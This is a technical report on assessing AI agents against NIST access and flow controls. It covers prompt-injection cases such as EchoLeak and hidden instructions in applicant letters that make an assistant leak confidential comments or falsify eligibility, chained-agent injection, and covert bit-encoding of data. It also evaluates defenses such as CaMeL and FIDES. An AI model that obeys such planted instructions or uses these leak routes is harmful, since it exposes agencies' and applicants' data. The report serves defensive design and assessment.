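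Real attempts aren't independent, as CAISI's repeated trials show. If every attack had worked 57% of the time on each try, 25 tries would have raised the average success rate to almost 100%, but it reached only 80%. Some combinations of attack and task must hardly ever work, however often the attacker repeats them. The formula assumes independence, so it overstates the chance of success for an attacker who keeps sending the same ineffective letter.

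It also overstates the defense's strength, and this error is the more dangerous one. The 1% bound applies only to the collection of attacks from which the assessor drew her 300. A real attacker can look outside that collection, and will do so once the known attacks stop working. More trials of existing attacks against MetaSecAlign would only have made the 2% estimate more precise, while attacks designed for it succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

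### The case for keeping the procedures

NIST doesn't think AI needs a new kind of assessment. Its slides from a May meeting, *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), say that the controls "will largely be similar to those required for any type of software" and that organizations using the planned AI overlays can rely on the existing SP 800-53A guidelines. NIST describes its Risk Management Framework, the process behind federal authorization, as technology neutral and applicable to any type of system "without modification".

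Most of a language-model application is ordinary software, including the accounts, the file permissions and the code that executes tool calls, so it is reasonable to assume that this part behaves the same way every time. The assessor can test that code by replacing the model with a script that issues every tool call the policy forbids, such as an email to an outside address or a request for a file in another office's folder. In doing so, she assumes that a hostile letter has already manipulated the model. If the software refuses every call, the result holds whatever the model does, even after the provider changes the model.

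Ordinary code can still be wrong. Microsoft's output checks had gaps in EchoLeak and SearchLeak, and an assessor with a normal set of test cases might have missed both. But a programmer who finds such a gap can close it for every input of that form, and nobody can guarantee the same for a model.

The other argument in NIST's favour is that assessors already accept safeguards that work only some of the time. NIST says in the catalogue that biometrics "are probabilistic in nature", and has organizations limit how many times a user may try a fingerprint or face scan. Assessors also judge account reviews from a sample, and security training never stops every employee from clicking a bad link. Pillitteri, who wrote the revision of SP 800-53A for NIST, describes its procedures as customizable and aligned with an organization's stated risk tolerance. An agency could in principle state a tolerable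 rate of successful injections and test against it.

The comparison with biometrics doesn't hold for limits on attempts. A fingerprint reader detects each failed try and can lock the account after the fifth. The grants office takes letters from anyone, and a failed injection looks like an ordinary letter, so the software can't count failed attempts. Sampling accounts also differs from testing for injections, because accounts don't change in response to which ones the assessor picked.

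Phishing training is the closest comparison. Officials authorize systems knowing that some employees will click, because they limit what one employee's account can reach and because someone will probably notice. By this comparison, an agency can accept a model that sometimes obeys the wrong person, but only if the software around it limits the damage. NIST is right that SP 800-53A can be reused for that software. It is poorly suited to assessing the model's own behaviour, and assessors should avoid writing determination statements that depend on that behaviour.

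### Findings an assessor can sign

For the grants assistant, an assessor can use the usual tests to certify that the service account can't open files outside the grants office, that the email tool rejects recipients outside the agency, and that every tool call goes through the code that checks these rules and writes a log. If the provider offers fixed model versions, she can also use them to certify that the model in use is the one she tested.

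An assessor can report how the model performed under attack, along with the test conditions: the model version, the date, the number of trials and successes, how long the testers had, and whether they knew what defences were in place. Nasr and colleagues recommend that testers know the defences and that both people and programs carry out the attacks. An official can use the results to choose between products, but they no longer apply once the provider changes the model or the agency changes the system instructions or adds a tool.

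An assessor shouldn't certify that the assistant ignores instructions in letters, even after 300 clean trials. That claim gets a finding of "other than satisfied" and goes on the list of known weaknesses. She can certify that a filter scans every incoming letter, but not that it stops prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

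## Least privilege (AC-6) for agents and their accounts

Before an assessor can certify that the software around a model blocks certain files and recipients, someone has to decide which files and recipients the agent needs. AC-6 governs that decision. It calls for least privilege, "allowing only authorized accesses for users (or processes acting on behalf of users)" that are "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". An agent is a process acting for a user, so AC-6 covers it as written. The control is hard to apply to agents because it ties access to assigned tasks, and an agent usually gets its account long before anyone gives it a task.

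### AC-6, its enhancements and its neighbours

People often confuse AC-6 with two related controls. AC-3, access enforcement, requires a system to enforce whatever authorizations the organization has approved. AC-5, separation of duties, requires the organization to identify which duties to divide among different people and to set access rights accordingly.

Suppose the grants assistant's service account can open every folder in the agency, and the file server checks that account correctly on each request. The agency meets AC-3 but fails AC-6, because the assistant needs only the grants folders. Now suppose the assistant's work requires the rights to both recommend awards and release payments. AC-6 allows this combination, which AC-5 should prevent. But AC-5 refers to the duties of "individuals", so the agency has to decide for itself whether to apply it to software.

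Of the AC-6 enhancements, AC-6(8) most closely addresses agents. It requires the system to prevent software the agency lists from running with more privilege than the user who runs it. NIST is concerned that users could otherwise indirectly gain privileges that nobody assigned to them. For example, an officer without access to the procurement folder could get its contents by asking an assistant whose account has access.

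NIST left AC-6(8) out of all three baselines, so an agency that adopts the moderate baseline unchanged doesn't have to apply it. An agency that adds it must still put the assistant on the list of software the control covers.

The moderate baseline includes the logging requirement AC-6(9), along with AC-6(10), which stops ordinary users from executing privileged functions. NIST mostly uses "privileged functions" to mean administrative tasks, such as creating accounts, managing cryptographic keys or switching off a safeguard. Reading a file and emailing it are ordinary functions, so a hijacked assistant could do both repeatedly without triggering either enhancement.

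AC-6(8) also has a gap, because it compares the software's privileges only with those of the user running it. In EchoLeak, Copilot ran with exactly the victim's permissions, so it would have met this control, even though the outsider who wrote the email had no permissions at all.

### Whose account the agent uses

An agency can let an agent borrow the employee's credentials, give it a shared service account, or give it an identity of its own.

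Letting an agent borrow a person's account is the quickest option to set up. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes people handing agents their personal and workplace credentials as a common pattern. Running an agent on an employee's computer under her local account has much the same effect. The agent can then do anything she can, and no one can tell from the logs which of them acted. MeriTalk reported that Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October, "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles."

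A shared service account separates the agent from the employee. But it needs enough access for everyone who uses the agent, so it probably has more than any one user needs. Developers also tend to give these accounts a static key, which works for anyone who obtains it. NIST notes that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends that every agent have its own identity. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), he distinguishes an agent doing a job for the business from one doing a task for a person. An agent that sorts support tickets for the business runs under its own identity and can read the queue but change only routing and labels. An agent that works for one engineer carries the engineer's identity as well as its own.

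In the second arrangement, the agent can do only what the agency permits both the agent and the user to do. For example, an officer's assistant cannot read the procurement folder if either the officer or the assistant lacks access.

Agencies can build this with existing standards. Under the widely used OAuth 2.0 standard, an authorization server issues tokens, which are digital passes that software presents to a service. The agent proves its identity, and the authorization server checks that the officer has delegated the task. It then issues a token that names both the agent and the officer, works for one service and soon expires. The mail server or file server checks the token before acting. Agencies can also tie a token to a cryptographic key held by the agent, so that a thief who copies the token can't use it.

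| Identity | What a hijacked agent can reach | Name in the log | AC-6(8), if the agency applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's credentials | Everything the user can reach | The user | Met |
| Shared service account | Everything the account can reach, whoever is asking | The account | Not met if the account can do more than the user |
| Own identity with delegated rights | What both agent and user may do, until the token expires | Both | Met |

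A separate identity also helps after an attack, because the agency can revoke the agent's access without locking out the employee. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents noted that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to several connected services. The workshop report calls for more work on revoking credentials and on containing agents through their authorizations, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

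None of this stops an agent from misusing access it legitimately has. Thakker makes this point about credential proxies, which keep a secret away from the agent and attach it to each outgoing request. The agent can't leak a secret it never sees, but an attacker who controls the agent can still get the proxy to attach the secret to a request the attacker chooses.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. A trusted program with real privileges uses them for the wrong party.

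In a hypothetical case from Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an employee asks her company's assistant for permission to view a customer's usage dashboard. To get the product working quickly, its developers have let the assistant use a shared administrator account. If a document the assistant reads contains hidden instructions to change someone's permissions, the system checks the administrator account's permissions and allows the change. The log then shows that an administrator made the change, but not who wanted it or whether anyone approved it.

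The proposed fix limits the assistant to one action. The workflow identifies Emily from her sign-in, finds the dashboard in a catalogue that lists only what she may discover, and shows her the exact request. Once she confirms, the workflow records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. The request system checks the submission against that record and accepts it once. A different dashboard needs a new confirmation, and unused authority expires. Emily must confirm through something the agent can't operate, such as a passkey for riskier requests, because a hijacked agent could otherwise approve its own actions.

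An agent can be a confused deputy in two ways, and delegated identity prevents only one of them. It stops Emily from using the assistant to do things she isn't authorized to do herself, but it doesn't stop an outsider from using the assistant to do things she is authorized to do but doesn't want done. EchoLeak was an attack of the second kind. Emily's workflow protects her because she sees and approves the specific action and the assistant has no authority to do anything else.

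### NIST's project on agent identity

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products, began work on agent identity in February 2026. In the draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how existing identity standards could apply to agents. They also asked how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully foresee, at deployment, which actions it will need, how to delegate a person's authority, and how to limit the harm after an injection has succeeded.

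The concept paper left out systems that only retrieve documents for a model, as well as outside agents from untrusted sources. The project would cover a grants assistant that searches, summarises and sends email, but not one that only searches and summarises, although EchoLeak showed that retrieval alone can be enough for data theft.

NIST received about 650 responses by email, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said there that standards are normally much more mature before the centre begins this kind of work. Most respondents who took a side wanted to adapt existing standards rather than replace them. In September the centre outlined a demonstration of agent identity in software development and operations, according to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for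 autonomous AI*.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October by three NIST staff and Tom Clancy of MITRE, sets out ten principles. Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should become involved when the stakes rise. The system should keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try, and should log the agent's actions in a record it can't alter.

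Separating permission from decision matters most for prompt injection, because an attacker who controls the model still can't change an access decision that ordinary code makes. NIST holds that guardrails alone are not enough and that stopping a confused deputy requires delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions together.

NIST also acknowledges that current standards and products don't fully meet every tenet. Its August post describes some of the gaps. Several specifications for reducing authority at each hand-off between agents are still in development. Work on binding an agent's credentials to a consumer's identity is at an early stage. There may be no standard for deciding when to ask a person for approval. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that agents expect fine-grained answers from an identity infrastructure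 that is still maturing.

NIST plans to finish with a practice guide containing tested example systems. Until then, an agency can follow the tenets only as far as its products allow. The tenets don't change the wording of AC-6.

### A mail assistant with three rights

Suppose the grants office is considering giving an assistant three rights: reading outside mail, reading internal files, and sending mail to any address. Assume that the model obeys any hostile text it reads and that such text arrives only in outside mail. Theft means that the attacker receives the contents of an internal file. Damage means that the assistant takes some other action the attacker chose, such as sending a fraudulent message in the officer's name.

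| Reads outside mail | Reads internal files | Sends mail | Result of a hostile email |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Neither |
| Yes | No | No | Neither |
| No | Yes | No | Neither |
| No | No | Yes | Neither |
| Yes | Yes | No | Neither |
| No | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Yes | No | Yes | Damage only |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Theft and damage |

An assistant in the "neither" case can still cause harm, because any assistant that reads outside mail can give the officer a false summary of it, and she may act on that summary.

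Some entries also depend on how the agency defines the rights. An assistant that reads outside mail and internal files can leak data even if it can't send mail. EchoLeak, for example, got data out through Copilot's displayed answer. The agency has to treat displaying an answer as a way of sending data unless the software blocks outside addresses.

An assistant that reads outside mail and sends mail can also be used for theft if it can read the whole mailbox, because other applicants' letters contain their financial records. The entry "damage only" is accurate if the software shows the assistant one message at a time. An assistant without access to outside mail can still receive hostile text if a colleague saves an applicant's letter in a shared folder. The permission system then treats the letter as an internal file. The software would need a label showing where the text came from to recognize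 it as outside mail.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An assistant with all three can read an attacker's instructions, find the data and send it out, but removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

In October 2025, Meta published a related rule, the Agents Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it changes things or communicates externally. If the work needs all three, the agent should not run without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta's last property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting a record, which can harm the agency without leaking anything.

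Meta's rule mainly removes the worst combination of capabilities, so an agent that follows it can still do damage. For example, the rule allows an assistant to read outside mail and send messages, and an attacker can use that assistant for fraud.

The rule also restricts some agents that meet AC-6. If the office wants an assistant to answer applicants' letters from their files, the assistant needs all three rights, and an assessor could fairly find that AC-6 is met. Meta's rule would still forbid it to run unsupervised. In this respect the rule is closer to separation of duties, which restricts a combination of rights even when each one is useful.

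Human approval only weakly compensates for the extra right. NIST's August post warns that frequent requests train people to click "allow" without reading, and compares this to attackers sending login prompts until the victim accepts one. Federal officials disagree about how much approval is practical. At the October conference, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said a human must always be in the loop, while Rojas doubted that agencies could keep someone involved at every step after cutbacks.

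### Setting rights for each task

The grants officer may ask the assistant for a summary in the morning and a reply to an applicant in the afternoon. If the assistant's account has the permissions for both tasks, it has more access than either one needs.

Christodorescu and colleagues contrast agents with phone apps. An app's developer knows what the app is for and can declare the permissions it needs, and anyone can inspect the code to see whether it needs them. An agent has no fixed purpose or code. Their example is a request to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a website for managing software projects. The right policy, which nobody could have written before the request, lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and gives it no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session.

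Suppose the user then asks for a summary of the issue. The software could clear the agent's context and work out a new policy, which is secure but loses what the agent has learned. If it keeps the context, it has to set new rights while text from outsiders is already there. If a model drafts the policy from that context, hostile text could influence the policy. Christodorescu and colleagues want policy languages precise enough for software to calculate how each new rule changes the agent's total privilege.

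Some research systems, including Progent and MiniScope, already enforce narrow rights while the agent runs (cited in Parisel, 2026, *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*). In Progent, rules specify which tools the agent may call and with which inputs, and ordinary code checks each call against them. A developer can write the rules, or a language model can derive them from the user's request. Progent's developers reported that it greatly reduced successful attacks on test suites including AgentDojo. MiniScope works out which permissions a set of tool calls needs and asks the user for them, much as a phone does. Its developers reported that it added only a few percent to response times.

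The earlier finding that defences fail against attacks designed for them applies only partly to Progent. An attacker can't use prompts to make Progent's checking code ignore a rule, but he may be able to influence a model that writes the rules, and he can look for harmful actions that the rules allow. A low number of successful attacks in a test therefore depends on how strict the rules were for the tested tasks. An agency would do best to fix the assistant's rights based on the officer's own words before the assistant opens any letter. That works for "summarise application 117" but not for "deal with whatever this letter asks for".

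### Dividing the rights among several agents

Another approach is to give each agent a small part of the work. Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal recommended this at the October conference. In the grants office, one agent could read outside mail and save summaries in a shared folder, while another reads that folder and some personnel files and sends mail. Each agent has two of Meta's three properties, but together they have all three, so hostile instructions in a summary could lead the second agent to send personnel files to the attacker.

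Parisel proposes "least autonomy" as a way to find such combinations at the design stage. He represents an organization as a tree, with the whole agency at depth 0, offices at depth 1 and folders at depth 2. For two different folders, let D be the depth of the smallest unit that contains both. The distance between them is

d = F × 2^−(2D+1)

where F is a multiplier from 1 to 2 that rises with sensitivity. Two folders in the same office have D = 1, so d lies between 1/8 and 1/4. Two folders in different offices have D = 0, and d lies between 1/2 and 1. Crossing an office boundary therefore always counts for more than sensitivity within one office.

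Next, Parisel looks for agents that can pass information to each other, either because one can write something that another can read or because they can exchange messages. If they share a folder, he takes the largest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. The mail reader can write to the grants folder and the sender can read personnel files, so the distance is at least 1/2. If the agency has set its threshold at 1/2, the method links the two agents and flags the pair for closer review. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately would miss the connection.

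The threshold is a policy choice, and a link shows only that one agent might influence another, not that data flows between them. Parisel offers a theory and an illustrative example but no trial on working agents. He presents the method as a complement to checks made while agents run.

### When the task needs the right

Suppose the agency gets all of this right. An applicant writes to ask about application 117, and the officer tells the assistant to reply using the file. For this task the assistant can read only that file and send only one message, to the applicant's address.

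The letter contains hidden instructions, and the assistant puts the reviewers' confidential comments into its reply. The task required reading the file and sending a message, so the assistant stayed within its permissions. But because those permissions are narrow, the applicant obtains only one file, and sending more letters about his own application doesn't get him anyone else's.

The agency could go further by storing the comments separately and letting the assistant read only the part of the file that applicants may see. AC-6 still helps here because the agency can split the right to read the file into narrower rights.

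Least privilege helps much less when the danger is in the content of a permitted action. An assistant that records whether an application is eligible needs the right to write "eligible" or "ineligible" in one field. A letter containing injected instructions can make the assistant write "eligible" when the correct answer is "ineligible". The permission system can't distinguish that entry from a correct one, and no narrower right would prevent the wrong answer while still letting the assistant do its job.

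AC-5 offers a partial remedy, with the assistant proposing the entry and the officer recording it. The officer has to read the application herself, at least when the answer matters, or her approval adds little. Thakker separates duties in the same way for the engineer's agent, which can draft a change to the company's systems, but the change goes through ordinary review before anyone applies it.

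## Information flow enforcement (AC-4) inside a context window

When instructions in an applicant's letter make the grants assistant paste reviewers' comments into its reply, the assistant uses only rights that the task requires, but it sends the comments to someone who should not see them. AC-6 limits what the assistant can open and do, while AC-4 limits where information may travel once the assistant has it.

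### What AC-4 requires

AC-4 requires a system to enforce "approved authorizations for controlling the flow of information" inside the system and between connected systems, according to a policy the agency writes. NIST distinguishes this from deciding who may access information. For example, an officer may be allowed to read a file but not to forward it.

Three enhancements describe ways to enforce the policy. AC-4(1) bases flow decisions on attributes, such as labels, attached to the information, its source and its destination. An outgoing email could inherit the label of every file that went into it. AC-4(2) uses protected processing domains, separate spaces whose exchanges the system controls. An agency could run the model that reads strangers' letters in one domain and the code that sends mail in another. AC-4(3) covers rules that change with conditions, such as a new threat. A rule that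 stops an assistant from sending mail once it opens a stranger's letter would fit this enhancement.

NIST left all three out of the baselines. An agency with a moderate-impact system has to enforce some flow policy, but it can do so without labels.

Assessors can easily confuse AC-4 with SC-7, boundary protection, which requires a system to monitor and control communications at its external interfaces and key internal ones. A firewall that blocks mail to a forbidden domain helps meet SC-7 and may also enforce part of an AC-4 policy. But SC-7 applies at interfaces, and a context window has none between the agency's file and the applicant's letter. AC-4 also covers flows within the system, so it can apply to flows between those two documents.

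### Labels and how they combine

Most flow rules for agents derive from a model that Dorothy Denning published in 1976. Every piece of information gets a label, and some labels rank above others. Any two labels have a join, written ⊔, which is the lowest label that ranks at least as high as both. Labels with this structure form a lattice. Information made from two sources takes the join of their labels.

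Bell and La Padula had already applied ranked labels to confidentiality in 1973. Under their rules, a program running at Secret can't read Top Secret files, and it can't write to Unclassified ones, in case it carries Secret material down. Biba turned the rules around for integrity in 1977, so that untrusted data can't influence anything that requires trusted input. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, combine the two into one test. With C for confidentiality and I for integrity, information may flow from source s to destination d only if

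C(s) ≤ C(d) and I(s) ≥ I(d)

Information may flow only if the destination is at least as well protected as the source and the source is at least as trustworthy as the destination requires.

A confidentiality label can also list everyone who may read a document, as in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025). If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one file, and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both. An integrity label can likewise list everyone who might have written part of a document. Combining documents merges these lists, because any of the writers could have planted a malicious instruction.

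### Where the flow is in a language model

An agency can define information flow under AC-4 as network traffic around the application. Firewalls and gateways enforce that policy well, but EchoLeak used only permitted connections.

At the other extreme, the flow is the influence of each token on each output. A system that could measure this would let the assistant send a reply drawn from published guidance and block one drawn from the reviewers' comments, even with both in the context. But the model computes each new token from the whole sequence, and nobody can reliably trace which earlier tokens influenced it. Costa and colleagues mention a partial method that estimates which messages influenced a response, then regenerates it from those messages alone. The new response can carry a less restrictive label because its context left out the other messages, so the method doesn't really enforce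 a rule on token influence.

Asking the model to keep track of what it may disclose doesn't work either. When a model makes that judgment by reading text an adversary controls, "the enforcement mechanism and the attack surface coincide" (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026, *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*).

Between these extremes, an agency can track which documents enter the context and which actions leave it. Ordinary software can record both because it fetches each document and executes each tool call. It can treat everything in the context as having influenced everything that comes out, without tracking what happens in between. A short program can apply that rule to any model, including one that an attacker controls. This is the most detailed reading of AC-4 that an agency can enforce today. It overestimates the flow, so it is safe but restrictive.

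### A file, a letter and an outgoing email

Suppose the grants assistant uses two confidentiality labels, public and controlled, and two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted. The officer asks it to compare the file on application 117 with a new letter and email the result.

| Step | Label of what enters | Label of the context |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's request | public, trusted | public, trusted |
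| Agency's file on application 117 | controlled, trusted | controlled, trusted |
| Applicant's letter | public, untrusted | controlled, untrusted |

Security engineers say that the letter has tainted the context. The software now has to decide whether the assistant may send email.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use two rules from Costa's team for such decisions. The trusted-action rule requires that the model chose the call in a trusted context. The permitted-flow rule, for calls that send data, requires that every recipient may read that data. A call that sends data has to satisfy at least one of the two rules.

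An email to an outside address fails both rules, so the software refuses it. The software doesn't check the letter for an injection, so it would refuse even if the letter were harmless. An email to the officer's supervisor, who may read the file, satisfies the permitted-flow rule. A hostile letter could still distort that email, but it couldn't get the file out of the agency.

The trusted-action rule would have allowed the assistant to send the file to an outside auditor if the officer had requested it before the assistant opened the letter, because no untrusted text could have prompted the request. The rule lets people disclose information deliberately and stops outsiders from causing a disclosure.

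### Label creep

The officer asks the assistant to update a record and then to book a room. If both tools require a trusted context, the software refuses both requests, because the letter is still in the context and the label can't drop. The outside email therefore blocks every later action in the session that requires a trusted context.

The problem, called label creep, is older than language models. In one version of Biba's scheme, a program's integrity falls to that of the least trusted data it has read. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) reports that the LOMAC system brought this rule to ordinary operating systems and met the same conflict between security and usefulness.

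Costa's team measured the effect using AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. A basic agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 93% of the Slack tasks. Once the software tracked labels and enforced the policy, the agent completed 20% with no attacker present.

An agency that does not clear the context before each task could ask a person to approve each blocked action. Kolluri and colleagues propose having the person endorse the untrusted text instead, which relabels it as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the officer endorses it once instead of approving ten actions. But if she misses an instruction hidden in the email, her endorsement removes the protection from all ten.

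### A second model in quarantine

In 2023 Willison proposed keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. His pattern uses two models. A planner has tools but sees only trusted text, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Suppose the officer asks for a summary of the letter, to be sent to her supervisor:

1. The planner reads the officer's request and asks for the letter.
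2. The software fetches the letter and stores it in a variable. The planner sees only the variable's name, "letter1".
3. The planner asks for a summary of letter1. The quarantined model writes it, and the software stores it as "summary1".
4. The planner tells the email tool to send summary1 to the supervisor. The software inserts the text as it sends the message.

A hostile letter can make the summary false, but it can't add a recipient. The planner model chooses the recipients, and its context stays trusted because it never reads the letter.

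The pattern fails when the next step depends on what the letter contains. If the officer says "schedule a meeting if the applicant asks for one", the planner has to learn something from the letter. The software can limit what it learns by forcing the quarantined model to answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. A choice among 8 options carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, too few to carry a written instruction.

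Ten such answers, however, can together carry up to 30 bits, enough to encode a nine-digit Social Security number, since 10⁹ is slightly less than 2³⁰. If the quarantined model has read both a confidential file and a hostile letter, and an outsider can observe actions that depend on its answers, the agency has to limit the number of answers as well as their size.

A small answer can also do all the harm by itself, since one bit is enough to turn "ineligible" into "eligible".

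### CaMeL: a plan written as a program

Willison's pattern protects the sequence of actions but not the data passed to them. Suppose the officer asks the assistant to send the award notice to the address in the applicant's latest letter. An attacker who forges that letter with his own address will receive the notice, even though the letter contains no instructions to the model and the sequence of actions doesn't change.

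CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, also tracks the data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Before any tool runs, the planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter executes the program line by line and calls the quarantined model when the program needs to extract something from text. The interpreter tags every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the arguments and their tags and allows or denies the call.

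In the example, the address carries a tag showing that it came from the letter. If a policy required award notices to go only to addresses from the agency's own records, the interpreter would stop the email.

CaMeL checks each call as it comes up, so a plan can run for a long time before failing at the last step. It also has no natural way to express a rule about the whole plan, such as requiring the assistant to close every case it opens. Nikolaou's team adds a check of the whole program before it starts. Their tool converts the program into a finite set of states and tests whether any path through them breaks a rule. If one does, the tool gives the planner an example of the failure so it can write a better plan.

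The plan that gives CaMeL its security also rules out open-ended requests, because the letter can determine which branch of the program runs but can't add a step.

### What happens when CaMeL agents talk to each other

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested a chain of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent read a database of job applicants, an orchestrator summarised the results, and a third agent sent messages. The user asked them to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

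The first two agents followed their plans, but the orchestrator included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. The third agent's planner read the planted instruction and added an outside email to its plan. Combining agents can therefore be unsafe even when each one is sound on its own.

The remedy is for a parent agent to send its instructions in one channel and any data from tools in another. The interpreter then rejects any instruction that depends on tool output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent. With the two channels, no attack succeeded in 949 trials per model.

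That average is over five models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger adaptive attacks might still succeed. They ran CaMeL without data policies, so the results cover only its protection of the plan.

On AssetOpsBench, a test of multi-step professional work, running CaMeL on each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The two channels reduced it by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for those two models.

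### FIDES: hiding only what would taint

FIDES, the system from Costa's team, doesn't write the whole plan in advance. Its planner chooses one action at a time, as in an ordinary agent, and the software manages the labels:

1. A tool returns a result, with labels on its parts. An email's date might be trusted and its body untrusted.
2. The software shows the planner every part that wouldn't change the context's label, and stores the rest in variables.
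3. The planner can pass a variable to another tool, ask the quarantined model a question about it, or open it and accept the taint.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels of the context and of the arguments against the policy.

For the meeting request, the planner asks the quarantined model whether the letter proposes a meeting and receives a yes or no. FIDES records the answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted free text. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the details and passes them to the calendar without reading them.

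With GPT-4o, 152 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against a basic agent. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its policy checks off and none with them on. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes with the checks on, but Costa's team inspected such cases by hand and excluded them because the policy had blocked or permitted the action or the attack had altered only text.

The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed with no attack under way.

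| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent, policy enforced | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, policy enforced | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES completes half of the tasks on average across the four settings. That is about 8 percentage points more than the basic agent under the same policy and 34 points fewer than the basic agent with no policy. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering, used the variables better and increased FIDES's lead over the basic agent under the same policy to 16 points.

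Some of the loss will remain with any model, because in over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks the right action depends on what the agent reads. Many banking tasks consist of opening a file and following its instructions, which the policy exists to prevent. Costa et al. also left fixed-form answers out of this test because few AgentDojo tasks needed them, so the figures don't show how well those answers work.

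### How large the cost is

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. Kolluri and colleagues put the performance loss from CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30%, but argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it sets a protected agent that may never ask for help against an unprotected one that acts freely. Real products ask the user to approve actions with consequences.

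Kolluri's team counts how many approvals each agent needs to finish its tasks. Even simple label tracking reduced approvals by up to a factor of 1.5 without lowering the number of tasks completed. The team's agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and gives the planner the labels and policies that apply, so the planner can avoid opening untrusted text too early. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals.

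This is the better measure for an agency that would require approvals anyway, but the lost tasks matter more to an agency that wants the assistant to run unattended.

### Systems from 2026

SPA, by Girrens and Wang, goes further than CaMeL in fixing the plan in advance. The planner writes a complete plan once per request, in a small language with six kinds of step, and a checker traces the labels through the plan before any tool runs. If the plan fails the check, SPA ends the request without letting the planner revise it, so an attacker can't use repeated failures to steer the planner towards a plan that passes.

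SPA also carries labels from one request to the next. If the assistant saves the details of a forged invoice on Monday and the officer asks it to pay the invoice on Tuesday, the account number still has its untrusted label, and SPA can refuse to use it for a payment. On Tuesday, the planner sees a description of the saved item but not its contents.

On AgentDojo, using the small model GPT-5.4 nano, the label checks reduced successful attacks from 0.4% (four of 949) to zero, but they also cut completed tasks by almost half, from 53.0% to 29.0%. The fixed plan had already stopped nearly every attack, so the labels added very little security on this test. Labels are useful mainly against attacks that change data without changing the plan, as the forged invoice does, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that AgentDojo barely tests delayed attacks of that kind.

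Conflux uses people's permissions instead of labels. Its software records who wrote everything that influenced an action and permits the action only if all of those people have permission to take it. If Ava asks the assistant to update a customer record from Ben's report, both need the right to update that record. An agency can take these permissions from its existing access lists.

This approach suits work among colleagues who have accounts. The grants applicant has no permissions on the agency's system, so his letter would block every action it influenced, which is another case of label creep. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest planning the order of reading, so that the assistant either finishes sensitive actions before it opens a stranger's text or opens that text in a separate session. They make no claim about how many tasks their system can complete, and their AgentDojo tests only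 involve reading data, so they don't show whether it stops harmful actions.

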